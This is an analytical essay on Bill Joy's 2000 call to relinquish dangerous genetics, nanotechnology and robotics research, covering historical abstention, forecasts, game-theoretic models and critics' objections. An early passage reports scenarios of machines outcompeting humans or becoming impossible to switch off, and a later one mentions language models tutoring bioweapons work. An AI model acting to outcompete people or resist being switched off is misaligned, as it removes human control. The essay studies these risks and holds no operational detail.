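# Giving up dangerous research: Bill Joy's proposal and the historical record of abstention

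## Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research

Relinquishment is the deliberate choice not to pursue a line of research, or a technology, because of its dangers. Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave the word that sense in his April 2000 *Wired* essay, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that humanity should stop seeking certain kinds of knowledge because the resulting technologies could destroy it. The practice is older, since atomic physicists tried to hold back in 1939. States, companies and laboratories have since abstained, or promised to abstain, from lines of work involving biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, gene splicing, risky virus experiments, human cloning, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, and artificial intelligence.

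Joy was an unlikely person to make the case because he had developed the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and worked on the programming language Java. Markoff (2000) observed in a 13 March news report that such warnings had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream.

### The argument

Joy said his unease began in the autumn of 1998, in a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to become robots or merge with them. The essay he then wrote is about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, which he shortened to GNR.

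Joy thought self-replication set these fields apart. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered microbe or a suitably designed machine can copy itself, and the copies can make more. In 25 years of work on computer networks, Joy had seen that runaway copying could at worst take down a machine or a network. In the physical world it could do far more damage. He feared that genetic engineering could produce a plague that kills selectively. In nanotechnology he feared the assembler, a molecular machine that builds objects from individual atoms and molecules, which the engineer Eric Drexler had described in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. If assemblers could copy themselves and escaped, they might consume the biosphere, an outcome nanotechnologists called "grey goo". Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could start it.

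Joy took part of his worry about robots from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior machines to outbid humans for energy and materials until people could no longer afford to live. He took another part, with evident discomfort, from the manifesto of the convicted bomber Theodore Kaczynski, who warned that people might hand over so many decisions to machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Neither scenario requires a malicious user or a laboratory accident, so measures that keep dangerous tools away from terrorists would do little about this part of Joy's fear.

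Joy's next premise concerns malicious users. Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activities. GNR technologies, Joy claimed, would need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or individuals. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The premise explains why he wanted to intervene at the research stage. Governments can monitor the mining and refining of uranium, but anyone can copy an idea once it exists. The premise also makes his remedy much harder to carry out. If one knowledgeable person is enough to cause a catastrophe, abstention can tolerate hardly any defectors, meaning people, companies or states that go ahead while others abstain.

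Joy added that corporations were developing GNR under competitive pressure and in pursuit of large profits, whereas governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century, largely in their own laboratories. Nobody stood to profit from publicising the dangers. The work was also dual-use, meaning usable for both beneficial and harmful ends, so a government could not simply confine it to a national laboratory. Joy pictured a series of small advances, each sensible on its own, adding up to great power and great danger without an obvious moment at which to stop.

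Joy then considered whether people could live with the technologies and defend themselves. He dismissed flight into space because it would abandon most of humanity and the dangers might follow the emigrants. Drexler had proposed an active nanotechnological defence, a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy answered that such a system could attack the biosphere itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He also cited the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that a total shield for American missile defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the technology behind it would yield weapons far worse than missiles.

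Joy's case for relinquishment depends heavily on his claim that shields against these technologies would fail, but this is the least developed part of his essay. He explained in detail why a shield would fail only for nanotechnology. For genetics and robotics he asserted that "similar difficulties" apply, that no shield would come in time, and that building one would be at least as dangerous as going without. He did not consider possible defences against an engineered disease, such as vaccines or early detection, or why they should be as dangerous as the disease. Having ruled out the other options, he called relinquishment the only realistic alternative left, and defined it as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

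Joy did not specify which kinds of research to give up. He approved of golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, provided its developers took proper care, and he expected genetic engineering to bring treatments for most diseases, so he cannot have meant all of genetics. He thought humanity would have to agree on what it wanted before it could know what to give up. Relinquishment in his sense could therefore mean anything from a ban on self-copying nanomachines to a halt in large parts of molecular biology. Much of the later dispute depends on how broadly the term is read. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) described the developments as inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. His own narrower version, fine-grained relinquishment, would give up specific dangerous designs or experiments but keep the field.

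### His precedent and his means of checking

To show that a powerful actor could give up something powerful, Joy cited the American abandonment of biological weapons. This was unilateral restraint, meaning that the United States held back without a promise that others would do the same. As Joy told it, the government realised that inventing such weapons would take enormous effort but that a rogue state or terrorist group could easily copy them, so a country that invented them would be arming its enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then turned the policy into coordinated restraint, in which states hold back under an agreement that binds the others too. Joy hoped that such successes would make restraint a habit, though the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and went on to build biological weapons in secret.

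The precedent supports Joy's reasoning about copying better than it supports his remedy. The American government owned its programme and could close it by order, whereas Joy had just argued that companies all over the world were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit. His essay also includes a case in which researchers did not stop. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had joined largely from fear that Hitler would get one. They carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the first test, and Joy put this down to momentum.

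Joy wrote that the difficulty of verifying whether others are keeping a promise to abstain is "directly proportional to the difficulty of distinguishing relinquished from legitimate activities". Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell forbidden activity from permitted activity. Nuclear technology was fairly distinguishable in 1945, because military and civilian uses were reasonably separable and instruments could easily detect the radioactivity from a test. But a laboratory designing a vaccine may look much the same from outside as one designing a plague.

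Joy therefore called for inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so this model was weaker than he implied. Inspectors would have to examine computer networks as well as buildings, and companies would need new legal protection for their trade secrets before they would let anyone in. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt an ethical code resembling the Hippocratic oath, and to report violators even if doing so caused them serious personal harm. An oath binds only those willing to swear it, so it would not restrain the fanatic of his second premise, though a colleague who had sworn it might report him.

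Joy was not confident that any of this would happen, and told Markoff in a telephone interview that he doubted anyone could rein in development in the commercial world.

### How the forecasts have fared

In one of his two dated predictions, Joy thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was "quite likely within the next 20 years", or by about 2020, but it did not happen. *The slow road to digital matter*, by the physicist Richard Jones on Soft Machines, describes Drexler's kind of nanotechnology as "largely unrealised" some two decades after Kurzweil predicted it would arrive in 2025.

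Current experiments are still some distance from a self-copying molecular assembler. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes fixing small three-legged molecules to a silicon wafer and pressing a flat silicon chip against one molecule at a time. The molecule's tip bonds to an atom on the chip. When the two surfaces separate, the molecule either leaves a pair of carbon atoms behind or pulls a silicon atom away. The first design left carbon in 107 of 197 attempts. A redesigned molecule removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin (four degrees above absolute zero) and all 100 trials at 77 kelvin, and the team used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. The work took place in an ultra-high vacuum, operators chose each molecule by its image under a microscope, and nothing in the apparatus copies itself. The newsletter Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, which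 is enthusiastic about the work, states that it is not a molecular assembler. The *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) still places assemblers in the future, starting with microscopic ones and ending with vast parallel arrays of nanoscale ones.

In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, the commentator James Pethokoukis notes that the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American funding programme that began in 2000, never pursued Drexler's vision, "possibly" because of fears like those in Joy's essay. If so, this would count as relinquishment by withholding funds. Jones gives good reasons to doubt that Joy's warning prevented the machines. Scientists in other countries were not bound by a dispute among Americans, and if the machines were easy to build, someone in China would probably have built them by now. He thinks Drexler's followers underestimated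 the practical difficulties and perhaps chose the wrong model. At the scale of a cell, random thermal motion and sticky surfaces dominate, and living things exploit those conditions in ways that have little in common with gears and bearings. Nobody knows how to build Drexler's machines, so their absence doesn't show that anyone chose to hold back.

Drexler had also changed his views. According to the Foresight Institute's *Atomically precise manufacturing as the future of nanotechnology*, he and others concluded within several years of his book that self-replicating assemblers were neither necessary nor desirable, since a kind of stationary factory could do the job better, and that deliberate misuse was a much greater danger than grey goo. On that view, the replicator was one design among several, and engineers could abandon it and still develop nanotechnology.

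Joy's other dated forecast was that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he equated with human-level computing power. He also thought an intelligent robot possible by then. Jones considers AI's progress over the past twenty years beyond doubt, but acknowledges that opinions differ on whether it leads to superhuman machines. Joy expected nanotechnology and computing to advance together, each contributing to the other, but so far only computing has advanced at roughly the pace he predicted.

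The missed date also matters for judging Joy's proposal. If governments had interpreted the proposal broadly in 2000 and stopped nanotechnology research to prevent grey goo, they would have acted against a threat that was not coming. They might also have stopped work on the nanoscale drug carriers that, as Jones recounts, later delivered the messenger RNA in the Moderna and BioNTech covid vaccines.

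### The forms restraint can take

"Giving up research" can refer to several policies, which stop different things. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas takes up Joy's question and distinguishes delay from restraint, by which he means holding back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it.

Scientists can withhold publication, continuing their experiments but sharing the results with only a few people, as they did at Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb. Secrecy can slow a rival or a terrorist, but it does not protect against an accident in the laboratory doing the research.

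If a government or company withholds funds for research, the work may continue with money from elsewhere. Research on climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter warming, is an example. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, found that research funders had avoided significant commitments to it, but that a few small experiments went ahead anyway, helped by private or unrestricted money, unclear rules and experimenters' concealment of their intentions.

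A moratorium is a voluntary or imposed stop that lasts for a limited time or until certain conditions are met. After reviewing twelve historical cases, Herzog and Parson distinguish moratoria by purpose. Some provide time to assess and manage a risk, some express a position in a conflict of principle, and some serve as bargaining tools to help parties reach a wider agreement. The purpose determines what should end the moratorium, but proposers often leave the purpose vague. Herzog and Parson collected eighteen proposals for a climate-engineering moratorium, and most did not say what benefit it would bring or how. A permanent ban has no end point, so its supporters must believe that no later discovery could make the activity acceptable, or that any exit clause would encourage evasion.

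People can also develop a technology and agree not to use it. SRM360's *SRM bans and moratoria* describes advice that the European Commission's chief scientific advisers gave in 2024 on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. They recommended an EU-wide moratorium, which a scientific and political consensus could lift, and in the longer term a global non-deployment agreement with no stated conditions for lifting. Both would still allow small, controlled outdoor experiments. This arrangement suits a technology that is harmless at small scale, but it would not protect against grey goo, because a single successful experiment might cause the disaster.

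Any of these can be unilateral or coordinated. Maas describes a common suspicion that neither approach will work for a valuable technology, because a lone abstainer gives up too much and a group cannot negotiate, monitor and enforce its agreement. He thinks people suspect this partly because they remember the weapons that states built and forget those that were only planned, such as the physicist Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb. Maas concedes that motives are hard to determine from the historical record. Some abandoned projects were too costly or seemed unworkable, others ended because of bureaucratic infighting, and only a few were dropped out of real concern about risk.

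### Four tests for a case of abstention

Because the motives for abstention and the forms it takes vary so much, it helps to ask the same four questions about every case. The first is whether enough actors joined, and how many is enough depends on the technology. When a project takes a national budget, a handful of governments may suffice, but if Joy was right that small groups could do the dangerous work themselves, nearly everyone with the relevant training would have to join.

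It may take decades to learn whether those who signed or publicly pledged to give up research kept their promise. Finding out also means checking for work that they redefined, renamed or moved abroad so that the promise no longer covered it.

Joy's problem of verification is whether others can tell that someone has given up the research. This is separate from whether they have actually given it up. Even if they have, a rival who cannot check may go ahead out of fear.

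The hardest of the four questions is whether the reduction in danger outweighed the losses from abstaining, because answering it requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The losses include cures and defences that nobody developed, and any advantage that passed to less careful people. The benefit may be close to zero if the feared technology was never within reach, and the example of assemblers shows how easily even a well-informed engineer can misjudge that.

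## The main objections and the replies to them

Several of Joy's best-known critics shared his fears. Kurzweil wrote that he often ended up defending Joy's scenarios in public against people who thought them impossible. The physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001 and agreed that the dangers were real, as he recounted two years later in The New York Review of Books. Both men objected to Joy's remedy, relinquishment. Some critics thought it could not work, while others thought it would sacrifice too many cures or too much freedom. A few thought Joy had forgotten the ordinary ways in which societies slow a technology down.

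### Separating the useful from the harmful

The oldest objection predates Joy's essay by 45 years. In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". As evidence he cited military secrecy, which had kept classified science apart from open science for perhaps five years. He expected any division of a technical field into useful and harmful subjects to dissolve within ten years. Because the sciences depend on one another, he thought only stopping all technological progress would hold back a dangerous branch permanently.

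Kurzweil borrowed the same reasoning from Kaczynski, with whom he agreed on little else, and applied it to nanotechnology. Medicine needs progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computing, so a society cannot keep the medicine and drop the rest. Many industries were also making things smaller for their own reasons, so nanotechnology was not a single project that someone could cancel.

Kurzweil said that he and Joy disagreed about the "granularity" of what to give up. One of his examples of fine-grained relinquishment was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute that nanotechnologists agree not to build anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. Another was the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a machine has to fetch the instructions for its own replication from a secure central server, so the operators can stop the copying by refusing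 to send them. Drexler similarly recommended machines that would quickly stop working without some essential ingredient that is rare in nature, as the philosopher Max More noted in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000).

These designs protect against accidents by careful people. As More pointed out, careless or malicious developers would refuse them, and Joy's case depended heavily on malicious users. Kurzweil also conceded that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, where organisms carry their own genetic instructions. Both he and Joy expected the danger to arrive first in biology.

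Kurzweil and Joy later agreed on a different approach for biology. In 2005 government and university scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed about 50 million people, and the American health department published its full genome in GenBank, a public database. The journal *Science* had required publication of the sequence as a condition of printing the paper. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called publishing the genome "extremely foolish". They considered it more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, because a virus needs no plutonium or enriched uranium and could kill far more people. They suggested that scientists publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might partly explain the virus's virulence, and share the complete sequence only with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances.

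In the article, Joy, an advocate of broad relinquishment, and Kurzweil, a critic of it, agreed on a specific item to withhold. The case also illustrates von Neumann's difficulty, because the same work could serve both defense and harm. Supporters of publication argued that the reconstructed virus had yielded insights that could help scientists detect and defend against future pandemics. The agreement also came too late. The genome had already been published, and Kurzweil and Joy admitted that "un-publishing" it would be like gathering horses back into the barn.

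Von Neumann's own figures allow a more modest policy. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, quotes the passage about lions and lambs and replies that a few years of separation could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society. The objection therefore counts heavily against a permanent division of knowledge but much less against a five-year moratorium for a stated purpose.

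### Driving the work underground

Kurzweil predicted that abandoning broad areas of technology would push them underground, where work would continue without ethics or regulation. The least responsible practitioners, such as terrorists, would be the only ones with deadly expertise. More called this unilateral disarmament in his Extropy Institute essay. He thought partial relinquishment was worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave powerful tools with those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition".

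How far this objection holds depends on what a hidden group can do without help. Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research, more than access to materials. He also observes that universities and similar institutions still produce most fundamental advances in the life sciences. If those institutions gave up a line of work, a hidden group would have to make the discoveries itself, without the published papers and trained graduates it might otherwise rely on. The objection is therefore weak where difficult discoveries remain, and much stronger once the method has been published.

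Clancy expects the obstacle to shrink. In a 2023 working paper, Soice and colleagues showed how language models could tutor someone in developing biological weapons, though critics complained that they did not compare the models with an ordinary web search. Clancy is unsure how far anyone could get without the practical laboratory skill that texts do not convey.

The breadth of the ban also matters, because outlawing an entire discipline gives everyone in it a reason to hide or emigrate, whereas a biologist barred from one experiment can still do many others openly. Kurzweil was objecting to broad abandonment, and his argument mostly doesn't apply to the fine-grained version he proposed himself. A state can still hide a large and skilled programme, because it has the staff and money that a terrorist group lacks.

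### One defector is enough

Suppose that N groups are able to do the dangerous work, that they decide independently, and that each has a chance p of going ahead in a given year. The chance that they all abstain is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one proceeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each group independently has a 1% chance of defecting each year, the chance that at least one of a hundred groups defects is 63% a year, and the expected wait for the first defector is about 1.6 years. With ten groups, the chance is just under 10% a year and the expected wait is about 10.5 years. Over a decade, the chance for ten groups also reaches 63%, because they have as many opportunities to defect as a hundred groups have in one year.

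Under the formula, a government can delay the first attempt by reducing the number of groups able to do the work, for instance by controlling equipment, or by making each group less willing. Cutting the number of groups has nearly the same effect as cutting each group's chance of trying by the same factor. A hundred groups with a 0.1% chance each produce a yearly risk of 9.5%, almost the same as ten groups with a 1% chance each. The formula gives only the chance that somebody tries. Whether one attempt is enough for a catastrophe depends on the technology, and Joy feared that with self-replicating technologies it would be.

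Defectors need not be malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers agents who care only about the common good, each of whom can launch a project that affects everyone. If each acts on a personal judgement of the project's value, the project goes ahead more often than it should, because the most optimistic agent decides for all the others. For example, suppose five laboratories each have a 16% chance of wrongly judging a harmful project beneficial. If any of them may act alone, the chance that at least one does is 58%. If all five follow a majority vote, the chance that the project goes ahead is about 3%.

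*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the curse to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth. A sensible bidder therefore bids below their own estimate, and a sensible scientist should lower their estimate of a project's value if others could have launched it but did not. The advice reverses when any one participant can block a project, because the most pessimistic participant then decides. Bostrom and his colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone.

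Armstrong accepts the theory of the unilateralist's curse but doubts that it applies everywhere. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangers. Entrepreneurs are supposed to back ideas that most people consider worthless. He thinks the curse is serious where society has prepared no safeguards, which he expects with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. All three conditions apply to what Joy feared. History supports the principle less than the theory does, and the critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that proponents of the idea concede this.

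Independence is the least realistic assumption in the formula. Scientists read the same journals, apply to the same funders and have similar worries about their reputations, so they tend to make similar decisions. If a hundred groups all made the same choice every time, the yearly chance that at least one proceeds would be 1%, the same as for a single group. If instead nobody were tempted in nine years out of ten, and each group had an independent 10% chance of proceeding in the tenth, each group's average would still be 1% a year. The yearly chance that at least one proceeds would then average about 10%, compared with 63% if the groups were fully independent.

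With this correlation, about ten groups would proceed at once in the tempting year, perhaps because a discovery had suddenly made the work look easy. One defection can also cause others, because the remaining groups lose their reason to hold back. So although shared norms make defection rarer, when restraint fails, it may fail in many places at once.

### Rivals who must race

Kurzweil called relinquishing technological progress "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". A two-player game shows when this objection about incentives holds. Each cell of the table lists side A's payoff, then side B's. T is the payoff to a side that proceeds while the other abstains.

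| | B abstains | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| **A proceeds** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let T be 4. If B abstains, A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by abstaining. If B proceeds, A gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by abstaining. Proceeding is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Game theorists call this a dominant choice. Both proceed and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both abstained. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to abstain does not help, because each side still gains by breaking it.

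Now let T be 2. If B abstains, A gets 3 by abstaining and only 2 by proceeding, so mutual abstention is stable because neither side gains by leaving the agreement. Mutual racing is also stable, since a side that abstains alone still gets 0. If A thinks B will abstain with probability q, abstaining is worth 3q on average and proceeding is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, so abstaining is better only when q exceeds one half. A side that would prefer restraint may therefore race because it cannot tell what its rival is doing, and verification matters most in this case.

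Whether T is closer to 4 or to 2 depends partly on the technology. Von Neumann feared that even minor inventions in nuclear weaponry could decide a conflict before the other side devised countermeasures, and a government that believes this will set T high. A self-spreading plague that would also kill its makers' families has a low T. Joy feared catastrophes of this kind, which should make restraint between governments easier. The danger does less to restrain a company that would keep all the profit and bear only a small share of the damage.

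States can also change T. If they were certain to detect a lone proceeder and could impose a penalty worth 2, the first game would become the second. Repetition has a similar effect. Suppose the two sides play the T = 4 version repeatedly, and each abstains until the other cheats, then proceeds in every later round. Cheating gains 1 in the current round and loses 2 in every later one, so neither side gains by cheating if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. This works only if the sides discover cheating in time and no single round settles the contest.

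### The benefits lost

Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because somebody might misuse the technology. More's Extropy Institute essay went further and described ageing and death as a "serial extinction of humanity" that new technology might end.

Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has tried to quantify the benefits and dangers of science. His preferred estimate is that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He weighs this benefit against the dangers of what he calls the "time of perils", a period in which small groups can engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature.

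In the simplest version of his model, a parent's child will be born just as the time of perils begins. From then on, everyone faces an extra yearly risk d of dying in a biological catastrophe. The parent must decide whether to halt science for one year, which would delay the danger by a year.

Let U be the value of a lifetime. Without the pause, the child spends one more year in danger, at a cost of dU. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the total cost is 2dU. The benefits of science arrive slowly, and Clancy assumes that only the grandchild enjoys them. Higher income adds a proportion x to the value of the grandchild's life and longer life adds a proportion y. Science should continue if

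2dU < (x + y)U,

and the break-even risk is therefore (x + y)/2.

To estimate x, Clancy assumes that a year of science raises all future incomes by 0.25%, which increases the value of a life by about 0.125%. For y, he starts with world life expectancy, which was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about a third of a year annually. He credits science with 56% of that rise, which gives 0.261%. The break-even risk is then about 0.2% a year, or 0.12% in his preferred, more elaborate model.

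Clancy compares these figures with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 170 participants were superforecasters (people with a strong record on short-term questions), and the rest were specialists in the relevant fields. They made forecasts, debated them in groups and revised them. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period, and the median specialist gave 10.25%. Clancy converts the forecasts into an extra yearly risk of death between 0.002% and 0.04%. Even the higher figure is a third of his stricter break-even point, so on these numbers pausing science would do more harm than good.

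Clancy's result changes when he includes the possibility that civilisation ends. The specialists' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction was about 140 times the superforecasters'. If the specialists are right and the long-run future is worth more than about a hundred years of present human welfare, then in one version of the model it is better not to speed science up. If the superforecasters are right, only someone who values the far future extremely highly would oppose speeding it up. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity, so there is little data to support either position.

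Clancy's pause stops all science, but most proposals for relinquishment are narrower, and the same arithmetic can favour a narrow ban. Suppose one field produces a hundredth of the benefits of science but is the only route to the danger. Pausing that field alone would break even at a risk of 0.002% a year, the bottom of Clancy's range of forecasts, compared with 0.2% for pausing all science. Lost benefits are therefore a very strong argument against a general halt but can be a weak one against a ban on a few experiments, if somebody can identify the right ones.

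### Enforcement and freedom

Max More argued that Joy should have been explicit about the methods rulers have used to suppress knowledge, including book burning and state control of science. In his Extropy Institute essay, he wrote that coercion would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". He also claimed that authoritarian control would fail, but left that argument for a separate response.

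Dyson developed the point about freedom in *The New York Review of Books*, noting that the Davos organisers had asked him to take an extreme position. By then Joy had published a more specific programme in *The Washington Post*. It kept the oath and relinquishment and added an international body to examine dangers in public, strict liability that would force companies to insure themselves against the consequences of their products, and international control of technologies too dangerous to sell. Dyson regarded control and relinquishment as censorship of scientific inquiry, and he wanted any decision on a ban to take the loss of freedom into account.

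Dyson's model was John Milton's *Areopagitica*, the 1644 argument against the licensing of books. Milton granted that books could do great harm and that the authorities should punish those that did, but only after publication. Dyson proposed replacing "book" with "experiment" in Milton's argument. He did not think Parliament's fears had been foolish, because religious doctrine had helped to drive the English civil war and the Thirty Years' War, and a dangerous book could lead to deaths.

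Punishment after the event makes sense when the damage is limited and the authorities survive it. It does little against a pathogen that keeps spreading after the police arrest its maker. Dyson himself admired a case of prior restraint, the gene-splicing guidelines that biologists drew up in the 1970s, which forbade the most dangerous experiments before any had hurt anyone. He approved because the biologists had adopted the rules voluntarily, so his disagreement with Joy was mostly about who should impose a prohibition.

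The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the opposite case in *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn (described in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*). Most balls do some good, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states have limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has limited ability to govern itself, and people have widely varying motives. A general ability to survive black balls would require far more preventive policing and global governance.

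If Bostrom is right, a free society that refuses such controls may not survive. But his claim is a hypothesis, and nobody knows whether there is a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invents it. The controls are also dangerous, since a government able to find every hidden laboratory could also find every dissident and might be impossible to remove.

How harsh enforcement has to be depends largely on how many people could do the forbidden thing. Inspectors could watch ten large laboratories without troubling anyone else. But if home biology kits allowed anyone with basic training to kill millions, as in one of Bostrom's examples, the police would have to watch everyone with that training. Even Kurzweil, who opposed Joy's proposal, listed computer-assisted monitoring by law enforcement among the protections he supported.

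### Whether society restrains technology anyway

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of the Xerox Corporation, and the researcher Paul Duguid thought Joy had overlooked controls that already existed. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they wrote that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". They accused Joy of tunnel vision, meaning that he extrapolated a technology and left out the people around it.

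Nuclear power is the main example in *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001). In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted household uranium supplies and family nuclear rockets, and in 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century. The actual number was about 100. Technical problems, fiscal limits, protests, worried neighbours and regulators had slowed the industry. Genetically modified crops were meeting similar resistance. The company Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize contaminated other crops.

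These cases show that a technology can stall without an agreement to give it up. But the public could see nuclear plants and modified maize, and could oppose them or refuse to buy them, whereas nobody can boycott an engineered virus. Much of the resistance also came after an accident, such as Chernobyl, which is too late for a technology that allows only one mistake. Brown and Duguid credited Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells with helping to prevent the futures they predicted, because their warnings prompted people to act, and did not claim that social forces guarantee safety. By that reasoning, a call for relinquishment is itself one of the social forces that can slow a technology.

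Brown and Duguid's reassurance about machines is out of date. In 2000 they wrote that robots' intelligence was "profoundly hampered by their inability to learn in any significant way", and that computer science was about as far as it had ever been from matching a five-year-old's learning ability, linguistic competence, common sense or social skills. A year later they were "still waiting" for natural language processing. Programs that learn from large collections of text now converse, translate and write software, so the claims about learning and language no longer hold. These programs can also take part in a debate, one of the things Brown and Duguid said artificial life would have to do before it became more than a metaphor. Other items on their list, such as passing a law or summoning a constitutional convention, remain human activities. Their argument about social restraint does not depend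 on the mistaken claims about machines, but they can no longer dismiss Joy's fears about robots as premature because machines cannot learn.

The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos attacked Joy's confidence in prediction. In a column excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he wrote that people cannot agree even with hindsight whether cars have been good or bad for society, yet Joy wanted them to judge technologies in advance. Dertouzos preferred to wait until there was more than imagination behind the feared dangers. Molecular assemblers did not appear when Joy expected them to, which supports Dertouzos. But Dertouzos also wrote that faster chips would not necessarily make machines smarter, and greater computing power has since been a large part of what made learning programs work.

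In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil answered Dertouzos's doubts about foresight by arguing that one need not foresee every use of a technology to see the danger in every college biology laboratory being able to create self-replicating pathogens. Dertouzos replied that the ratio of good to evil uses matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant. Even if it does, the harm that one evil person can do can still change, and Joy's argument was about that harm. Dertouzos's doubts also apply to a technology's promised benefits, so they cannot by themselves settle whether to develop it.

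### Changing the order of arrival

If Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is right, relinquishment can only delay a dangerous capability, which points to a different policy. The conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Issues in Science and Technology's *Weapons and Hope* quotes a similar remark by Dyson about large projects. He thought that if a project is physically possible, one technological society in a million may feel driven to attempt it, however crazy it is.

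A delay can still be worthwhile if people use it to develop defences. Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Suppose an engineered plague would become possible in ten years and a reliable defence in fourteen, leaving the world exposed for four years. Delaying the plague by two years and bringing the defence forward by two would close the gap without permanently suppressing the knowledge. Kurzweil and Joy took both approaches in 2005, when they called for restrictions on publishing the influenza genome and a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against natural and man-made viruses.

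The order in which dangers and defences arrive matters more than the overall speed of research. A general pause that delays the plague and the defence by the same number of years leaves the world exposed for just as long. Clancy describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth can reduce the total danger, because a richer society spends more on safety and gets through its risky period sooner. The tournament forecasts somewhat support this. Clancy calculates that the specialists put the yearly probability of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity at 0.35% between 2030 and 2050, and at only 0.05% later in the century. He warns that the forecasts are too noisy to rely on heavily.

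Changing the order in which technologies are developed requires knowing which ones protect and which endanger. This raises von Neumann's problem of separating the lions from the lambs again, along with Dertouzos's doubts about foresight. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. The map would help a government choose what to delay, but also help anyone looking for a weapon. Von Neumann, who ruled out prohibition, expected no such overview. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* quotes his remedy, a long sequence of "small, correct decisions".

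The completion conjecture also gives no dates. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* complains that the image of the urn makes disaster seem inevitable if research continues, and worries that it will lead people to restrict science more than they need to. The timing matters a great deal in practice, because if "eventually" means two hundred years, people would have far more time to build a defence than in the five years that von Neumann allowed for military secrets.

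## Atomic physicists who tried to hold back, 1939 to 1950

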